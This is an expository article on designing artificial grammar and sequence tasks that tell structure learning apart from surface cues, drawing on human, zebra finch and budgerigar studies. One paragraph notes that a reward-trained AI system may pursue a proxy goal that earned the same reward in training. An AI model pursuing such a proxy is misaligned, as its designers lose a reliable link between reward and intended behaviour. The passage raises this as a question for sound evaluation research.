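# Designing synthetic tasks that tell structure learning apart from surface statistics

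## Artificial grammars and the question of what was learned

An artificial grammar is a small set of rules that an experimenter invents to generate strings of symbols, sounds or shapes. Psychologists show a learner some of the strings and then test how the learner responds to new ones. This is one kind of synthetic task, in which the experimenter builds the materials from a known structure, meaning the rule, state machine or goal that generates the correct answers. Adults, infants, monkeys, birds and computer models have all attempted such tasks, and in each case a learner who answers correctly may have learned either the structure or a surface cue. A surface cue is a feature of the items, such as a frequent pair of letters, that correlates with the correct answer but isn't the structure itself. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how to design a task that distinguishes these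 two kinds of learner.

### Reber's experiment

The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the standard procedure in his 1967 report *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars*. In *Implicit Learning*, Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues trace the study to Arthur Reber's meetings in the early 1960s with George Miller, a Harvard psychologist who had written with the linguist Noam Chomsky on formal grammars as models of language. Those grammars looked too complicated for a small child to learn, so some theorists concluded that children must be born with a universal grammar. Arthur Reber instead tried to reproduce the learning in a laboratory, on a small scale and with meaningless letters.

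In the training phase, people tried to memorise strings of consonants. All the strings came from one grammar, but the instructions did not mention any rules. Before the test phase, the experimenter told them that the strings had followed rules and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They did so better than chance but could not state the rules. Many later experiments confirmed this result, according to Perruchet's (2008) review in *Implicit Learning*. Reber concluded that people had abstracted the rules during training without trying to, and he called the process implicit learning.

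The effect is modest. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) ran the standard procedure with French psychology students, and two groups sorted 63.3% and 60.2% of the strings correctly, where guessing should give 50%. However, in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet collected 16 groups from 14 experiments who had taken this kind of test without training, and their accuracy ranged from 45% to 60%. Some test strings evidently look better formed than others to people who know nothing about the grammar, so an untrained group is a safer baseline than an assumed 50%.

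### A small grammar and its strings

Reber's grammar was a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states where each symbol leads from one state to the next. For example, a very small one has four states, starts in state 1, and allows only six moves. From state 1, M leads to state 2 and V leads to state 3. From state 2, T leads back to state 2 and V leads to state 4. From state 3, X leads to state 4. At state 4, the string can either end or continue with R, which leads to state 3.

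To generate a string, one walks through the machine and writes down the letter on each move. Taking M, then T twice, then V gives MTTV and ends in state 4. V followed by X gives VX. The walk through states 1, 2, 4, 3 and 4 gives MVRX. Because of the loops, these six moves can generate infinitely many strings. VRX is not one of them, because an opening V leads to state 3 and no R move leaves state 3.

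A learner could know a good deal about these strings without knowing the machine. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring symbols; a bigram has two and a trigram three. MTTV, VX and MVRX contain seven bigrams (MT, TT, TV, VX, MV, VR and RX), each occurring once. The transitional probability from one symbol to another is the number of times the second follows the first, divided by the number of times any symbol follows the first. M is followed once by T and once by V, so the transitional probability from M to T is 1/2. From R to X it is 1, because only X follows R. MT and RX are therefore equally frequent but have different transitional probabilities.

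The forbidden string VRX scores well on all such measures. Its first and last letters are legal in those positions, the training strings contain both of its bigrams, and all of VRX occurs inside MVRX. To reject VRX, a learner has to know that a V at the start leaves the machine in a different state from a V after M.

### Three accounts of what people learn

Most ungrammatical strings in the early experiments were easier to reject than VRX because they contained a pair of letters that the grammar never produces. People could reject them using different kinds of knowledge, and psychologists have proposed three. Reber proposed that people learn abstract rules equivalent to the automaton, which do not depend on the particular strings they saw. Lee Brooks proposed that people memorize whole training strings and call a new string grammatical if it resembles one of them. The third proposal is that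 people remember fragments, mainly bigrams and trigrams, along with which letters can begin or end a string.

Vokey and Brooks tested the second account in 1992 by varying resemblance and grammaticality separately. They counted a test string as similar if it differed by one letter from some training string, and as dissimilar if it differed by two or more letters from all of them. Perruchet reports that people accepted similar strings more often than dissimilar ones of the same grammatical status, so resemblance to whole examples matters. People also accepted grammatical strings more often than ungrammatical ones of the same similarity, which resemblance to whole examples does not explain. This second effect need not come from knowledge of rules, because grammatical strings also tend to contain more familiar fragments.

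The best-known case that people learn fragments rather than the grammar is the 1990 study by Perruchet and Pacteau. Two groups studied 20 letter strings. Another group of 30 students instead spent ten minutes learning a list of 51 letter pairs, which appeared in about the same proportions as in the strings. A list of pairs contains no information about longer sequences, so these students could not have abstracted the grammar from it. On the full test the pair group scored 57.2%, reliably below the string groups. But 16 of the 100 test items were ungrammatical because they began with an illegal letter, and the pair group had no way of knowing which first letters were legal. With those items removed, the pair group scored 61.0% and the string groups 59.3%, a difference well within chance.

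This shows that knowledge of pairs is enough to reach the usual score. It doesn't establish whether people who study whole strings rely on pairs, because two methods can produce the same percentage, and the experimenters had told the pair group before the test that pairs were what mattered. Perruchet and Pacteau also found a more serious problem with the test itself, which they had taken from an earlier study. A person who knew the legal pairs and first letters would misjudge only one of its 50 different strings (each appeared twice), VRRRM. On the other 49, perfect knowledge of the grammar and perfect knowledge of these fragments lead to the same answers, so no score on the test could show which of the two a person had learned.

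Their second experiment tested whether people had learned where pairs belong as well as which pairs are legal. All the learners studied whole strings. Of the 72 test strings, 24 were grammatical, 24 contained an illegal pair, and 24 contained only legal pairs but had one of them in the wrong place. This last group included VRX, which their grammar also forbids. The score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings people rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected by mistake, so guessing gives zero. People scored 19.6 on the strings with an illegal pair and 7.0 on those with a misplaced one. Control groups who had studied scrambled strings scored about zero on both. People therefore relied mostly on knowing which pairs were legal, but 7.0 is reliably above zero, so they also had some sense of where pairs belong. That sense seems to have concerned mainly the opening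 pair of a string.

People's inability to state the rules fits the fragment account as well as Reber's, because people who never learned the rules would have none to report. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for how they sorted whole strings, but the rules they gave in free reports could not. People evidently know more about the fragments than they mention when asked for rules.

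A surface cue can also bear little resemblance to the rule that produces it. Perruchet describes a 1990 experiment in which McGeorge and Burton had people do arithmetic on four-digit numbers that each contained one 3. Afterwards people had to say which of two numbers they had seen before. Both were new, but only one contained a 3, and people chose it more often than chance without being able to say anything about 3s, which looked like unconscious learning of a rule. Five years later Wright and Burton pointed out that numbers with a 3 contain fewer repeated digits. If the remaining digits are drawn at random from the other nine, about 31% of numbers with exactly one 3 contain a repetition, against about 54% of numbers with no 3. At least part of the success came from people rejecting numbers with repeated digits, a cue the experimenters had never intended to teach.

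None of this refuted the idea that people learn some rules. Reber and others pointed to people who could still sort strings after experimenters replaced every letter with a new one. Knowlton and Squire (1996) found that amnesic patients, who have severe trouble remembering what they have studied, sorted strings as well as healthy people did, and concluded that people learn both abstract information and information about particular examples. The patients' success is hard to explain if people sort by consciously recalling training strings and comparing them. It is easier to explain if people learn fragments, which might become familiar even when they can't recall where the fragments came from. What people rely on may also change with practice. Uddén and Männel (2018), in *Artificial Grammar Learning and Its Neurobiology in Relation to Language Processing*, cite evidence that chunk strength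 (the average number of times a test string's bigrams and trigrams occurred in training) predicts people's judgements early in training, while grammatical status predicts them better later. Pothos (2007), in *Theories of artificial grammar learning*, reviewed five decades of this research and found no satisfactory theoretical consensus.

### Why examples never single out one grammar

Part of the problem is mathematical and would remain even with perfect learners and flawless experiments. It involves two kinds of grammar, which linguists write as rules for replacing a placeholder, S, until no placeholder is left. The rules S → ABS and S → AB generate AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, or (AB)ⁿ for short. This grammar is regular because the placeholder appears only at the end of a replacement, and a finite automaton can generate the same strings. The rules S → ASB and S → AB generate AⁿBⁿ, some number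 of As followed by the same number of Bs. For example, S becomes ASB, then AASBB, then AAABBB. A grammar that allows symbols on both sides of the placeholder, as this one does, is context-free.

No finite automaton accepts exactly the strings AⁿBⁿ. Suppose one with k states did. Among the strings of 1 to k + 1 As, two of different lengths, i and j, must leave it in the same state, because there are more strings than states. Whatever follows then leads to the same result in both cases. Since the automaton accepts i As followed by i Bs, it must also accept j As followed by i Bs, which is not a legal string.

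The proof depends on n having no upper limit, but n always has one in an experiment. Suppose the training strings are AB, AABB and AAABBB. The table lists four grammars that generate all three strings and shows whether each also generates three new ones.

| Grammar | AAAB | AAAABBBB | ABAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AⁿBⁿ | no | yes | no |
| One or more As, then one or more Bs | yes | yes | no |
| Any string of even length that begins with A and ends with B | yes | yes | yes |
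| The three training strings and nothing else | no | no | no |

Strings generated by the grammar AⁿBⁿ, which requires more than a finite automaton, also fit simpler grammars that a finite automaton can handle. A longer training list would exclude some candidates, but it would never exclude a grammar that lists only the training strings or one that permits every string. Examples marked as wrong would at least exclude the permissive grammars, but learners in these experiments usually see none. What a learner takes from the examples therefore depends on the learner as well as on the examples, and the experimenter can find out only by testing strings that some of the candidate grammars permit and others do not. Experiments on whether monkeys and birds can learn AⁿBⁿ became controversial over this point.

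### Why experimenters use synthetic tasks

Natural language makes these problems worse. Adults have years of exposure that nobody recorded, and ten Cate, Gervain and colleagues (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, note that knowledge of what words mean can change what people learn in an experiment about grammar. Experimenters who write an artificial grammar know its structure and control every string the learner encounters. They can count each bigram in the training list and deliberately construct a string like VRX. As Uddén and Männel point out, the language is also new to every participant, and nearly the same materials work for infants, adults and animals. However, many artificial grammars lack the word classes and layered phrases of real languages, so success on one may be weak evidence of how people learn to speak.

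Researchers can generate and count a neural network's training data in the same way, and three kinds of claim about AI systems depend on the answer to the question that Reber's experiment left open. The first is that a network has learned an abstract rule, such as how to match nested brackets, rather than just reproducing bracket patterns common in its training data. The second is that a network trained only to continue sequences, such as the moves of a board game, has formed a world model, an internal representation of the game's states and how they change. The third is that a system trained by reward pursues the goal its designers intended, rather than a proxy goal that earned the same reward in training but favors different actions in other situations.

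## State the claim and its rivals, and test where they disagree

Perruchet and Pacteau exposed the weakness of an earlier test by working out how a person who knew only fragments would respond to each string. An experimenter can do this before testing anyone. The experimenter states a rival explanation, a simpler way of producing the same answers, precisely enough to make predictions, then looks for discriminating items, which are test items where the claimed structure and the rival predict different responses. An experiment on zebra finches shows what can happen without such items.

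### What the finches did

*What do animals learn in artificial grammar studies?* (Beckers, Berwick and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that van Heijningen's team published in 2012. Finches heard strings made of two bird sounds, A and B. They learned to respond to ABA and BAB, which earned them food, and not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA, which brought punishment. The experimenters wanted to know whether the birds would learn the rule "respond if the first and last sounds are the same". That rule gives the right answer for all six training strings, but so do many others.

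Once the birds could tell the two groups apart, the experimenters played them ABBA and BAAB, which begin and end with the same sound, and ACA and CAC, which also do but include a new sound. The birds responded to all four about as rarely as to the strings they had learned to refuse, so they were probably not comparing the first sound with the last. When the experimenters played four more strings, the birds responded to ABAB and BABA as they did to the rewarded strings, and to AABB and BBAA even less than to the refused ones. The experimenters concluded that the birds had learned a repeat rule, refusing any string where a sound comes twice in a row. This rule is modest but somewhat abstract, because it treats AA and BB alike wherever they occur.

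Beckers and colleagues think the birds may simply have remembered how the training strings sounded. The first three sounds always tell the groups apart, though the first two don't always, since each group has a string that begins with AB and one that begins with BA. A bird could compare the first three sounds of a test string with the strings it remembers and ignore the rest. For example, ABAB begins with the rewarded ABA, and ABBA begins with the refused ABB.

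Lind and Jon-And (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Sequences and animal intelligence* by looking at how the strings end. ABBA and BAAB end with BBA and AAB, which the birds had learned to refuse, while ABAB and BABA end with the rewarded BAB and ABA. The table lists the answer each of the four hypotheses predicts for every four-sound test string.

| Test string | Finches | First equals last | Repeat rule | First three sounds | Last three sounds |
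|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | refuse | respond | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| BAAB | refuse | respond | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| ABAB | respond | refuse | respond | respond | respond |
| BABA | respond | refuse | respond | respond | respond |
| AABB | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| BBAA | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The rule the experimenters set out to test gets four of the six strings wrong. The other three hypotheses get all six right, so these yes-or-no answers give no reason to choose among them.

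### The very low responses

Van Heijningen's team had also considered a memory account, in which the birds checked test strings for exact three-sound sequences from training. They rejected it because it didn't explain how strongly the birds avoided some strings. Memory for refused sequences would explain why the birds treated AABB and BBAA like refused training strings, but not why they responded to AABB and BBAA even less than to those strings. The repeat rule seemed to explain this better. Each refused training string contains one repeat, as do ABBA and BAAB, but AABB and BBAA contain two, which might make the birds avoid them more strongly.

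Beckers and colleagues reply that matching from the start of the string also predicts the difference. Two of the four refused training strings, ABB and BAA, share their first two sounds with a rewarded string, while AABB and BBAA share only the first. The refused training strings therefore resemble the rewarded ones more, on average, than AABB and BBAA do, and should draw a few more mistaken responses.

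Both explanations fit the group averages, but they predict different responses to the individual training strings. If the number of repeats matters, the birds should have responded about equally often to all four refused strings, since each contains one repeat. If the opening matters, they should have made more mistakes on ABB and BAA than on AAB and BBA. Counting the responses to each training string separately could therefore help decide between the explanations without a new test.

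Lind and Jon-And recount that the experimenters also retrained the same birds on a larger set, where they had to respond to ABA, BAB, ABBA and BAAB but not to eight strings that begin and end with different sounds. A bird that behaved as any of the three surviving hypotheses describes could not solve this task. ABBA, for instance, earns a reward although it contains a repeat, begins with ABB and ends with BBA. Performance dropped sharply, and only two birds reached the required accuracy, apparently by memorizing individual strings. The finches evidently did not find "first equals last" easy to learn. But all three hypotheses predict this difficulty, so it doesn't show which of them described the birds earlier.

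One member of the original team has since co-written a different account of the result, in which the finches respond to the positions of familiar sounds rather than to a shared structure (Petkov and ten Cate, *Structured Sequence Learning*, 2019).

### The trace memory model

Matching the last three sounds is a simplified version of a more general theory, which Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) state mathematically in *Memory for stimulus sequences*. They assume that an animal keeps only a separate memory trace for each sound, with no record of the order of sounds. The strength m of a trace, which lies between 0 and 1, grows at the rate r_up(1 − m) while the sound is present and fades at the rate r_down·m while it is absent.

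At the end of a string of As and Bs, the animal's memory is therefore just a pair of numbers, which one can plot as a point. The model predicts the strength of the response to a string x from its distance to the points for the training strings:

R(x) = g + h × (average distance to refused strings − average distance to rewarded strings)

The constants g and h only set the scale. The response is stronger the closer a string is to the rewarded strings and the farther it is from the refused ones.

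Suppose that each sound moves its own trace halfway to 1 and halves the other trace, and ignore the gaps between sounds. (These rates keep the arithmetic easy and are not fitted to the birds.) After ABA, the trace of A is 5/8 and that of B is 1/4. After BABA, they are 5/8 and 5/16, almost the same, because the opening B has nearly faded. If g and h are set so that the rewarded training strings score 1 and the refused ones 0, then ABAB and BABA score 0.68, and ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA all score about 0.27. The model separates the strings as the finches did, although with these rates it doesn't reproduce the extra-low responses to AABB and BBAA.

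Evidence for the model also comes from species other than finches. Ghirlanda and colleagues collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals and found that animals have particular trouble telling apart sequences that end alike. Accuracy was 8 percentage points lower when the sequences ended with the same stimulus, and 18 points lower when they shared the last two. In one experiment, pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials but hardly improved at telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000. The model fitted 68 datasets with an average error of 5.9%.

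That is a good fit, but the case for the repeat rule also rested on a good fit. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, object that Ghirlanda and colleagues never compared the model's accuracy with that of explicit rivals, such as a rule or a memory for positions, within a single species. They suggest that budgerigars may be an exception for sequences of sounds.

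*Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, a reply in a dispute about monkeys and apes, proposes a more informative comparison. Animals learn to tell the sequence AB from A alone in one task, from BA in another, and from B alone in a third. With the halving rates above, the distances between the memories are 0.56, 0.35 and 0.25, so the trace model predicts that the tasks become harder in that order. An animal that remembers the exact sequence should find them about equally hard.

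### Two strings that separate the four hypotheses

The finch experiment needed strings that begin like a rewarded string and end like a refused one, or the reverse. ABAA and AABA are the simplest pair. The predictions below follow from the training strings and are not experimental results.

| Hypothesis | ABAA | AABA |
|---|---|---|
| First equals last | respond | respond |
| Repeat rule | refuse | refuse |
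| First three sounds | respond | refuse |
| Last three sounds | refuse | respond |

Both strings begin and end with A, and both contain AA. ABAA begins with the rewarded ABA and ends with the refused BAA, while AABA begins with the refused AAB and ends with the rewarded ABA. Each hypothesis therefore predicts a different pair of answers. A single string could not do this, because one yes-or-no answer can split the hypotheses into at most two groups. With the rates used above, the full trace model gives ABAA a score of 0.03 and AABA a score of 0.68, which agrees with last-three matching.

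An experimenter can find such strings by checking every possibility, since there are only 16 strings of four As and Bs. Six of them begin or end with AAA or BBB, which never occurred in training, so at least one of the matching hypotheses makes no prediction about them. Van Heijningen's team used six of the remaining ten. The four they left out (ABAA, AABA, BABB and BBAB) are exactly the strings on which first-three and last-three matching disagree.

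### The general procedure

The same steps work for any claim about what a learner has learned. The experimenter writes down the claimed structure and every rival explanation that could have produced the training performance, then computes the answer each one predicts for every candidate test item. Items for which all the predictions match can show that the learner is still doing the task, but only items for which they differ are evidence for one explanation over another. When there are too many possible items to list, a program can generate a large sample and search it. If the question is which goal a system pursues, the items may be whole environments instead of strings.

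Items are most useful when a rival claim predicts a definite wrong answer. If the rival predicts only guessing, a poor score could equally come from tiredness or confusion. Watanabe and Tsuji included items of the first kind in an experiment with budgerigars, which saw three pictures in succession and pecked one key for the pattern XYX and another for XXY. In training, picture E appeared second only in an XXY sequence and third only in an XYX sequence. The test sequences FEF and FFE reversed this, so a bird that had learned E's positions should choose the wrong key both times. Of the two birds that reached this test, one tended to choose the wrong key on this kind of test sequence and two similar kinds, which is good evidence that it had learned positions. The other increasingly favored the XXY key as the sequences became less familiar.

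Birds can differ in this way even after identical training, so each learner needs its own score. Suppose half the finches matched the first three sounds and the other half matched the last three. As a group they would respond to ABAA half the time and to AABA half the time, which would look like guessing even though each bird always followed its own rule.

Before testing begins, the experimenter should also fix the hypotheses, their predictions and the difference in response that will count. Once the results are known, one can usually find a simple explanation that fits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes this complaint in a dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others think. Fletcher and Carruthers objected that the rival account, in which chimpanzees follow learned rules about behavior, accommodates each new finding only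 by adding another rule. The two memory explanations of the finch results were also proposed afterward, so their success on those six strings is weaker evidence than success on ABAA and AABA would be.

### Rivals that nobody listed

Even well-chosen test items separate only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the finches refused both ABAA and AABA, as the repeat rule predicts. A bird with no notion of repetition might also refuse both if it had memorized four sound patterns, AAB, ABB, BAA and BBA, and refused any string that contained one of them. This explanation is close to the memory account that van Heijningen's team considered.

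More strings of As and Bs would barely help. If a string contains both letters and a repeat, a run of two or more identical letters must sit next to the other letter, which produces one of the four refused patterns. A string without a repeat contains none of them. For strings of three or more sounds, the two explanations therefore differ only on those made of a single letter, such as AAAA.

New sounds could in principle separate the rival accounts, but the finches' reactions to ACA and CAC are hard to interpret. Neither string contains a repeat, so the repeat rule predicts a response, but the birds mostly did not respond. Beckers and colleagues grant that their own account doesn't explain this either, and suggest that the new sound put the birds off and that most preferred to avoid punishment. If so, a bird that doesn't respond to a new string may only be unsure. A task with two keys, like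 Watanabe and Tsuji's, avoids this particular ambiguity because the bird has to choose one pattern or the other.

There is no general way to complete the list of rivals, just as no set of examples singles out one grammar, because someone may always think of another rival that fits every answer so far. Passing a test can still rule out named rivals, and the claim becomes more credible as more of the plausible ones fail.

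### Whether to prefer the simplest rival

When several explanations fit, researchers on animal minds have often followed Conwy Lloyd Morgan's canon, the principle of preferring the explanation that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" mental faculties. Lind and Jon-And similarly argue that the trace model needs fewer assumptions than rules or grammars do.

Many philosophers reject the canon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick, among others, argue that it is often unclear what makes one faculty higher than another, and that different kinds of simplicity favor different explanations. For the finches, the repeat rule is simpler to state, since it needs one instruction where matching needs a memory of six strings, but matching requires simpler abilities. Neither standard clearly favors the first three sounds or the last three. Sober holds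 that simplicity counts as a reason only under particular background assumptions, which a researcher has to defend case by case.

Some defenses of the canon don't depend on simplicity. Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that Morgan rejected simplicity as a criterion. He reasoned that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so should be rarer. This makes the canon a claim about which abilities an animal is likely to have, and evidence can support or undermine it. But the evidence can become circular. If researchers credit associative learning (learning which events go together) whenever it fits the data, it will appear to be everywhere, which will then seem to justify crediting it again.

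Beckers and colleagues support their explanation with more than its simplicity. They argue that a bird must remember stretches of sound even to recognize A or B, so using a rule would require that memory and further abilities. They also cite a 2015 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which zebra finches relied mainly on the first part of four-syllable sequences. Both points make memory for sounds a serious rival, and the Chen experiment lends some support to matching from the start. But neither shows that the finches in the 2012 experiment lacked a repeat rule.

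Carel ten Cate, who took part in that experiment, accepts in *Assessing the uniqueness of language* (2016) that simpler strategies can explain most of the animal results that researchers had attributed to abstract rules. But he denies that this shows animals can't use such rules. Human adults and infants also tend to rely on local cues, such as an immediate repeat, when these give the right answer, even if they could classify the strings by their overall pattern.

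## Measure how far test items resemble training items

Two of the rival explanations of the finch results were that a bird responded to a new string because its opening or its ending matched that of a string that had earned food. Experimenters can measure this kind of resemblance before a test and choose test items so that grammatical and ungrammatical strings resemble the training strings equally. Learners who still prefer the grammatical strings must be using something other than the measured cue.

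### Chunk strength and related measures

The best-known measure is chunk strength, which one calculates as follows:

chunk strength = (training occurrences of all the string's bigrams and trigrams, added up) ÷ (number of bigrams and trigrams in the string)

A string of L symbols has L − 1 bigrams and L − 2 trigrams, so the divisor is 2L − 3.

Suppose the training strings are ABCD, ABCE and BCDE. The bigram BC occurs three times, AB and CD twice, and CE and DE once. The trigrams ABC and BCD occur twice, and BCE and CDE once. The test string ABCDE contains four bigrams, with counts of 2, 3, 2 and 1, and three trigrams, with counts of 2, 2 and 1. Its chunk strength, the mean of these counts, is 13/7, or 1.86. The test string ABDE contains five chunks. AB occurs twice in training and DE once, but BD, ABD and BDE never occur, so its chunk strength is 3/5, or 0.6.

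Two strings with five chunks each can both have an average score of 7 even if every chunk in the first occurred seven times and the second includes a chunk that never occurred. Researchers have therefore added other measures, and the table gives six of them for the same two strings.

| Measure | ABCDE | ABDE |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk strength | 1.86 | 0.6 |
| Chunk strength at the ends | 1.5 | 0.75 |
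| Never-seen chunks | 0 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Familiar chunks in new positions | 2 | 0 |
| Average transitional probability | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Fewest one-letter edits to reach a training string | 1 | 1 |

Chunk strength at the ends counts only how often a test string's opening and closing bigrams and trigrams opened or closed a training string. Openings seem to matter most to people. *Artificial Grammar Learning and the Transfer of Sequential Dependencies* (Tunney, 1999) describes a 1977 experiment in which Reber and Lewis asked people to put scrambled strings back in order. Participants produced a legal pair 82% of the time at the start of a string and 70% at the end.

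In *What is learned about fragments in artificial grammar learning*, people estimated how often they had seen pairs, and their estimates depended more on transitional probability than on frequency. An experimenter who balances only frequencies may miss the cue people are using.

The last measure is the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the test string into a training string. ABDE and ABCDE are equally close to training on this measure, since each is one edit away from the training string ABCE. ABDE is closer on positions, because DE and CDE both come one place later in ABCDE than in training. A set of strings that is balanced on one measure can therefore be badly unbalanced on another.

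### Crossing grammaticality with similarity

A balanced design uses test strings that are either grammatical or ungrammatical and either similar or dissimilar to the training strings, in all four combinations. McAndrews and Moscovitch (1985), in *Rule-based and exemplar-based classification in artificial grammar learning*, built such sets around individual training strings. For the training string VXRRR, the similar test strings were VXRRM (grammatical) and VXRRX (ungrammatical), which each differ from it by one letter. The dissimilar test strings were VXTVX (grammatical) and VXTVM (ungrammatical), which each differ from it by three.

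McAndrews and Moscovitch were responding to an early version of the experiments by Vokey and Brooks, in which similarity to a whole training string accounted for 12 times as much of the variation in people's judgments as grammatical status did. They suspected that people had seen a few strings so often that they had memorized them, so they doubled the number of training strings and repeated each one less. They told 30 students that the strings were possible names for home computers. In the test, the students chose the grammatical string from each of 48 pairs.

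Participants chose 56.8% of the similar grammatical strings, 49.3% of the dissimilar grammatical ones, 51.3% of the similar ungrammatical ones and 42.6% of the dissimilar ungrammatical ones. Similarity therefore added about 8 percentage points and grammaticality about 6. Within these averages, one group chose dissimilar grammatical strings 58.6% of the time and another only 40.0%, but McAndrews and Moscovitch formed the groups after the experiment, so chance could account for part of the gap. According to Tunney, the two effects were also about equal in the experiments Vokey and Brooks published in 1992.

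Perruchet (1994) objected that a string similar to a training string also shares more fragments with it. For example, a seven-letter string has 11 bigrams and trigrams. Replacing the middle letter changes five of them and replacing the last letter changes two, so the new string always keeps more than half of the original's fragments. People who knew only fragments would therefore prefer similar strings without remembering any whole string.

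Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*, report that when they gave similar and dissimilar strings equal chunk strength in a 1994 experiment, the effect of whole-string similarity disappeared. Vokey and Brooks (1994), in *Fragmentary knowledge and the processing-specific control of structural sensitivity*, defend a role for abstraction by citing a different kind of test, in which people still succeeded after the letters had changed.

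### Balancing chunk strength

The grammatical strings in the 1994 experiment still had higher chunk strength than the ungrammatical ones, so the experiment could not show whether people knew anything about the rules. Knowlton and Squire's 1996 experiment corrected this by nearly matching the average chunk strength, which was 7.2 for the grammatical strings and 7.0 for the ungrammatical ones. Eighteen healthy people and 11 amnesic patients went through a list of 23 training strings twice, writing each one down from memory, and then judged 32 new strings of four kinds, eight of each. The table shows the percentage of each kind that people accepted as grammatical.

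| Test strings | Healthy people | Amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, high chunk strength | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| Grammatical, low chunk strength | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Ungrammatical, high chunk strength | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Ungrammatical, low chunk strength | 28.1 | 30.7 |

The patients and the healthy people both accepted grammatical strings about 20 percentage points more often than ungrammatical ones, even though chunk strength was nearly equal between the two types. Chunk strength changed acceptance by about 26 points among ungrammatical strings and barely at all among grammatical ones. The patients probably didn't match the healthy people by consciously remembering chunks. In a second experiment, nine patients had to say which bigrams and trigrams had appeared in training. They were right 57.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, while a new group of healthy people scored 67.4%.

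The preference for grammatical strings was part of Knowlton and Squire's case that people learn something abstract, but they had balanced only the average chunk strength of the grammatical and ungrammatical strings. An ungrammatical string may contain a chunk that the grammar never produces, and which therefore cannot have occurred in training. Healthy people accepted 25.0% of the low-strength strings with such a chunk, but 41.7% of those whose only error was a legal chunk in the wrong place. Kinder and Assmann (2000), in *Learning artificial grammars*, point out that the grammatical and ungrammatical strings still differed in how many entirely new chunks they contained. People who disliked new chunks might therefore have appeared to know the rules.

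Kinder and Assmann doubt that anyone can balance every surface cue at once, so they used multiple regression, which estimates each feature's influence on a judgment while holding the others constant. They repeated Knowlton and Squire's experiment with 20 German students, ran a separate regression for each student, and averaged the results. Single letters and longer fragments helped predict the judgments. Grammatical status did not improve the predictions once the regression included the surface features.

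They also looked at how confident people were. As they interpret Reber's account, a person either knows that a string is grammatical or guesses. If so, plotting the share of grammatical strings accepted against the share of ungrammatical strings accepted, at each level of confidence, should give a straight line. If people instead judge strings by a graded sense of familiarity, the plot should be a curve of a particular shape. The results were consistent with familiarity. This test doesn't require a complete list of surface cues, but it is evidence only against all-or-none knowledge, since people who had learned some rules imperfectly might also be more or less confident.

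Regression can't show whether people responded to grammaticality or to chunk familiarity if nearly every grammatical string in a set has familiar chunks and nearly every ungrammatical one has new chunks. It therefore works best on a set in which the two features are already balanced as far as possible.

### The number of training strings

In 1997 Meulemans and Van der Linden balanced the number of new chunks as well as chunk strength, and they varied the length of the training list. People's judgments followed chunk strength after a short list and grammatical status after a long one. Meulemans and Van der Linden inferred that people begin with fragments and learn rules as they see more examples.

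Two years later Johnstone and Shanks found another imbalance. The grammatical test strings contained more chunks in the same positions as in training, and a regression showed that people had relied mainly on these familiar positions. Boucher and Dienes (2003), in *Two ways of learning associations*, note that for these strings, knowing where trigrams belong is equivalent to knowing runs of four letters. They conclude that people learn longer patterns as training continues, which would explain the change without any rules.

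A longer list of strings usually also covers more of what the grammar can produce. *Stimulus set size and statistical coverage of the grammar in artificial grammar learning* separated length from coverage and found that coverage affected learning but the number of strings did not.

A different grammar can avoid much of this trouble. Johnstone and Shanks used a biconditional grammar in *Similarity Effects in Artificial Grammar Learning*. It generates strings of eight letters in which each of the first four letters determines the letter four places later. No bigram or trigram can contain both letters of a linked pair, so it is much easier to give grammatical and ungrammatical strings the same short fragments. One group memorized the training strings, and another tested hypotheses to find the rules. Both groups then judged the same new strings.

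The memorizers preferred strings with familiar bigrams and trigrams, regardless of whether the strings were grammatical or similar to whole training strings. The group that had looked for rules preferred grammatical strings and showed no effect of similarity. Their result shows that the test could detect knowledge of the rules, which makes the memorizers' failure to prefer grammatical strings more informative.

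The training materials can also change how much people rely on fragments. In *Input Complexity Affects Long-Term Retention of Statistically Learned Regularities* (2019), 47 students learned an invented language of 14 words. Complex sentences made up 20% of the training sentences for one group and 80% for the other. The 80% group learned less of the grammar, and chunk strength predicted its judgments more strongly.

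### Acoustic similarity in animal experiments

Researchers who test animals on sounds have used similar grammars but paid less attention to these cues. Beckers and colleagues reanalyzed the strings from nine studies of birds and primates, including the finch experiment, using four measures of how much a test string sounds like a training string.

The first measure is containment, or whether a whole test string occurs inside a training string. In a study of tamarin monkeys, this was true of some grammatical test strings but no ungrammatical ones. The second is the longest unbroken stretch the two strings share. The third is whether they begin the same way, which may be especially important because an animal can start to react before a string has finished playing. For example, ABCFG and FGCDE each share three consecutive sounds with ABCDE, but only ABCFG begins like it.

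The fourth measure, cross-correlation, includes matches on both sides of a mismatch. It is the largest number of positions where the sounds match as one string slides along the other. ABCGEF matches ABCDEF in five positions and ABCGFE matches it in three, although ABC is the longest unbroken stretch that either shares with it.

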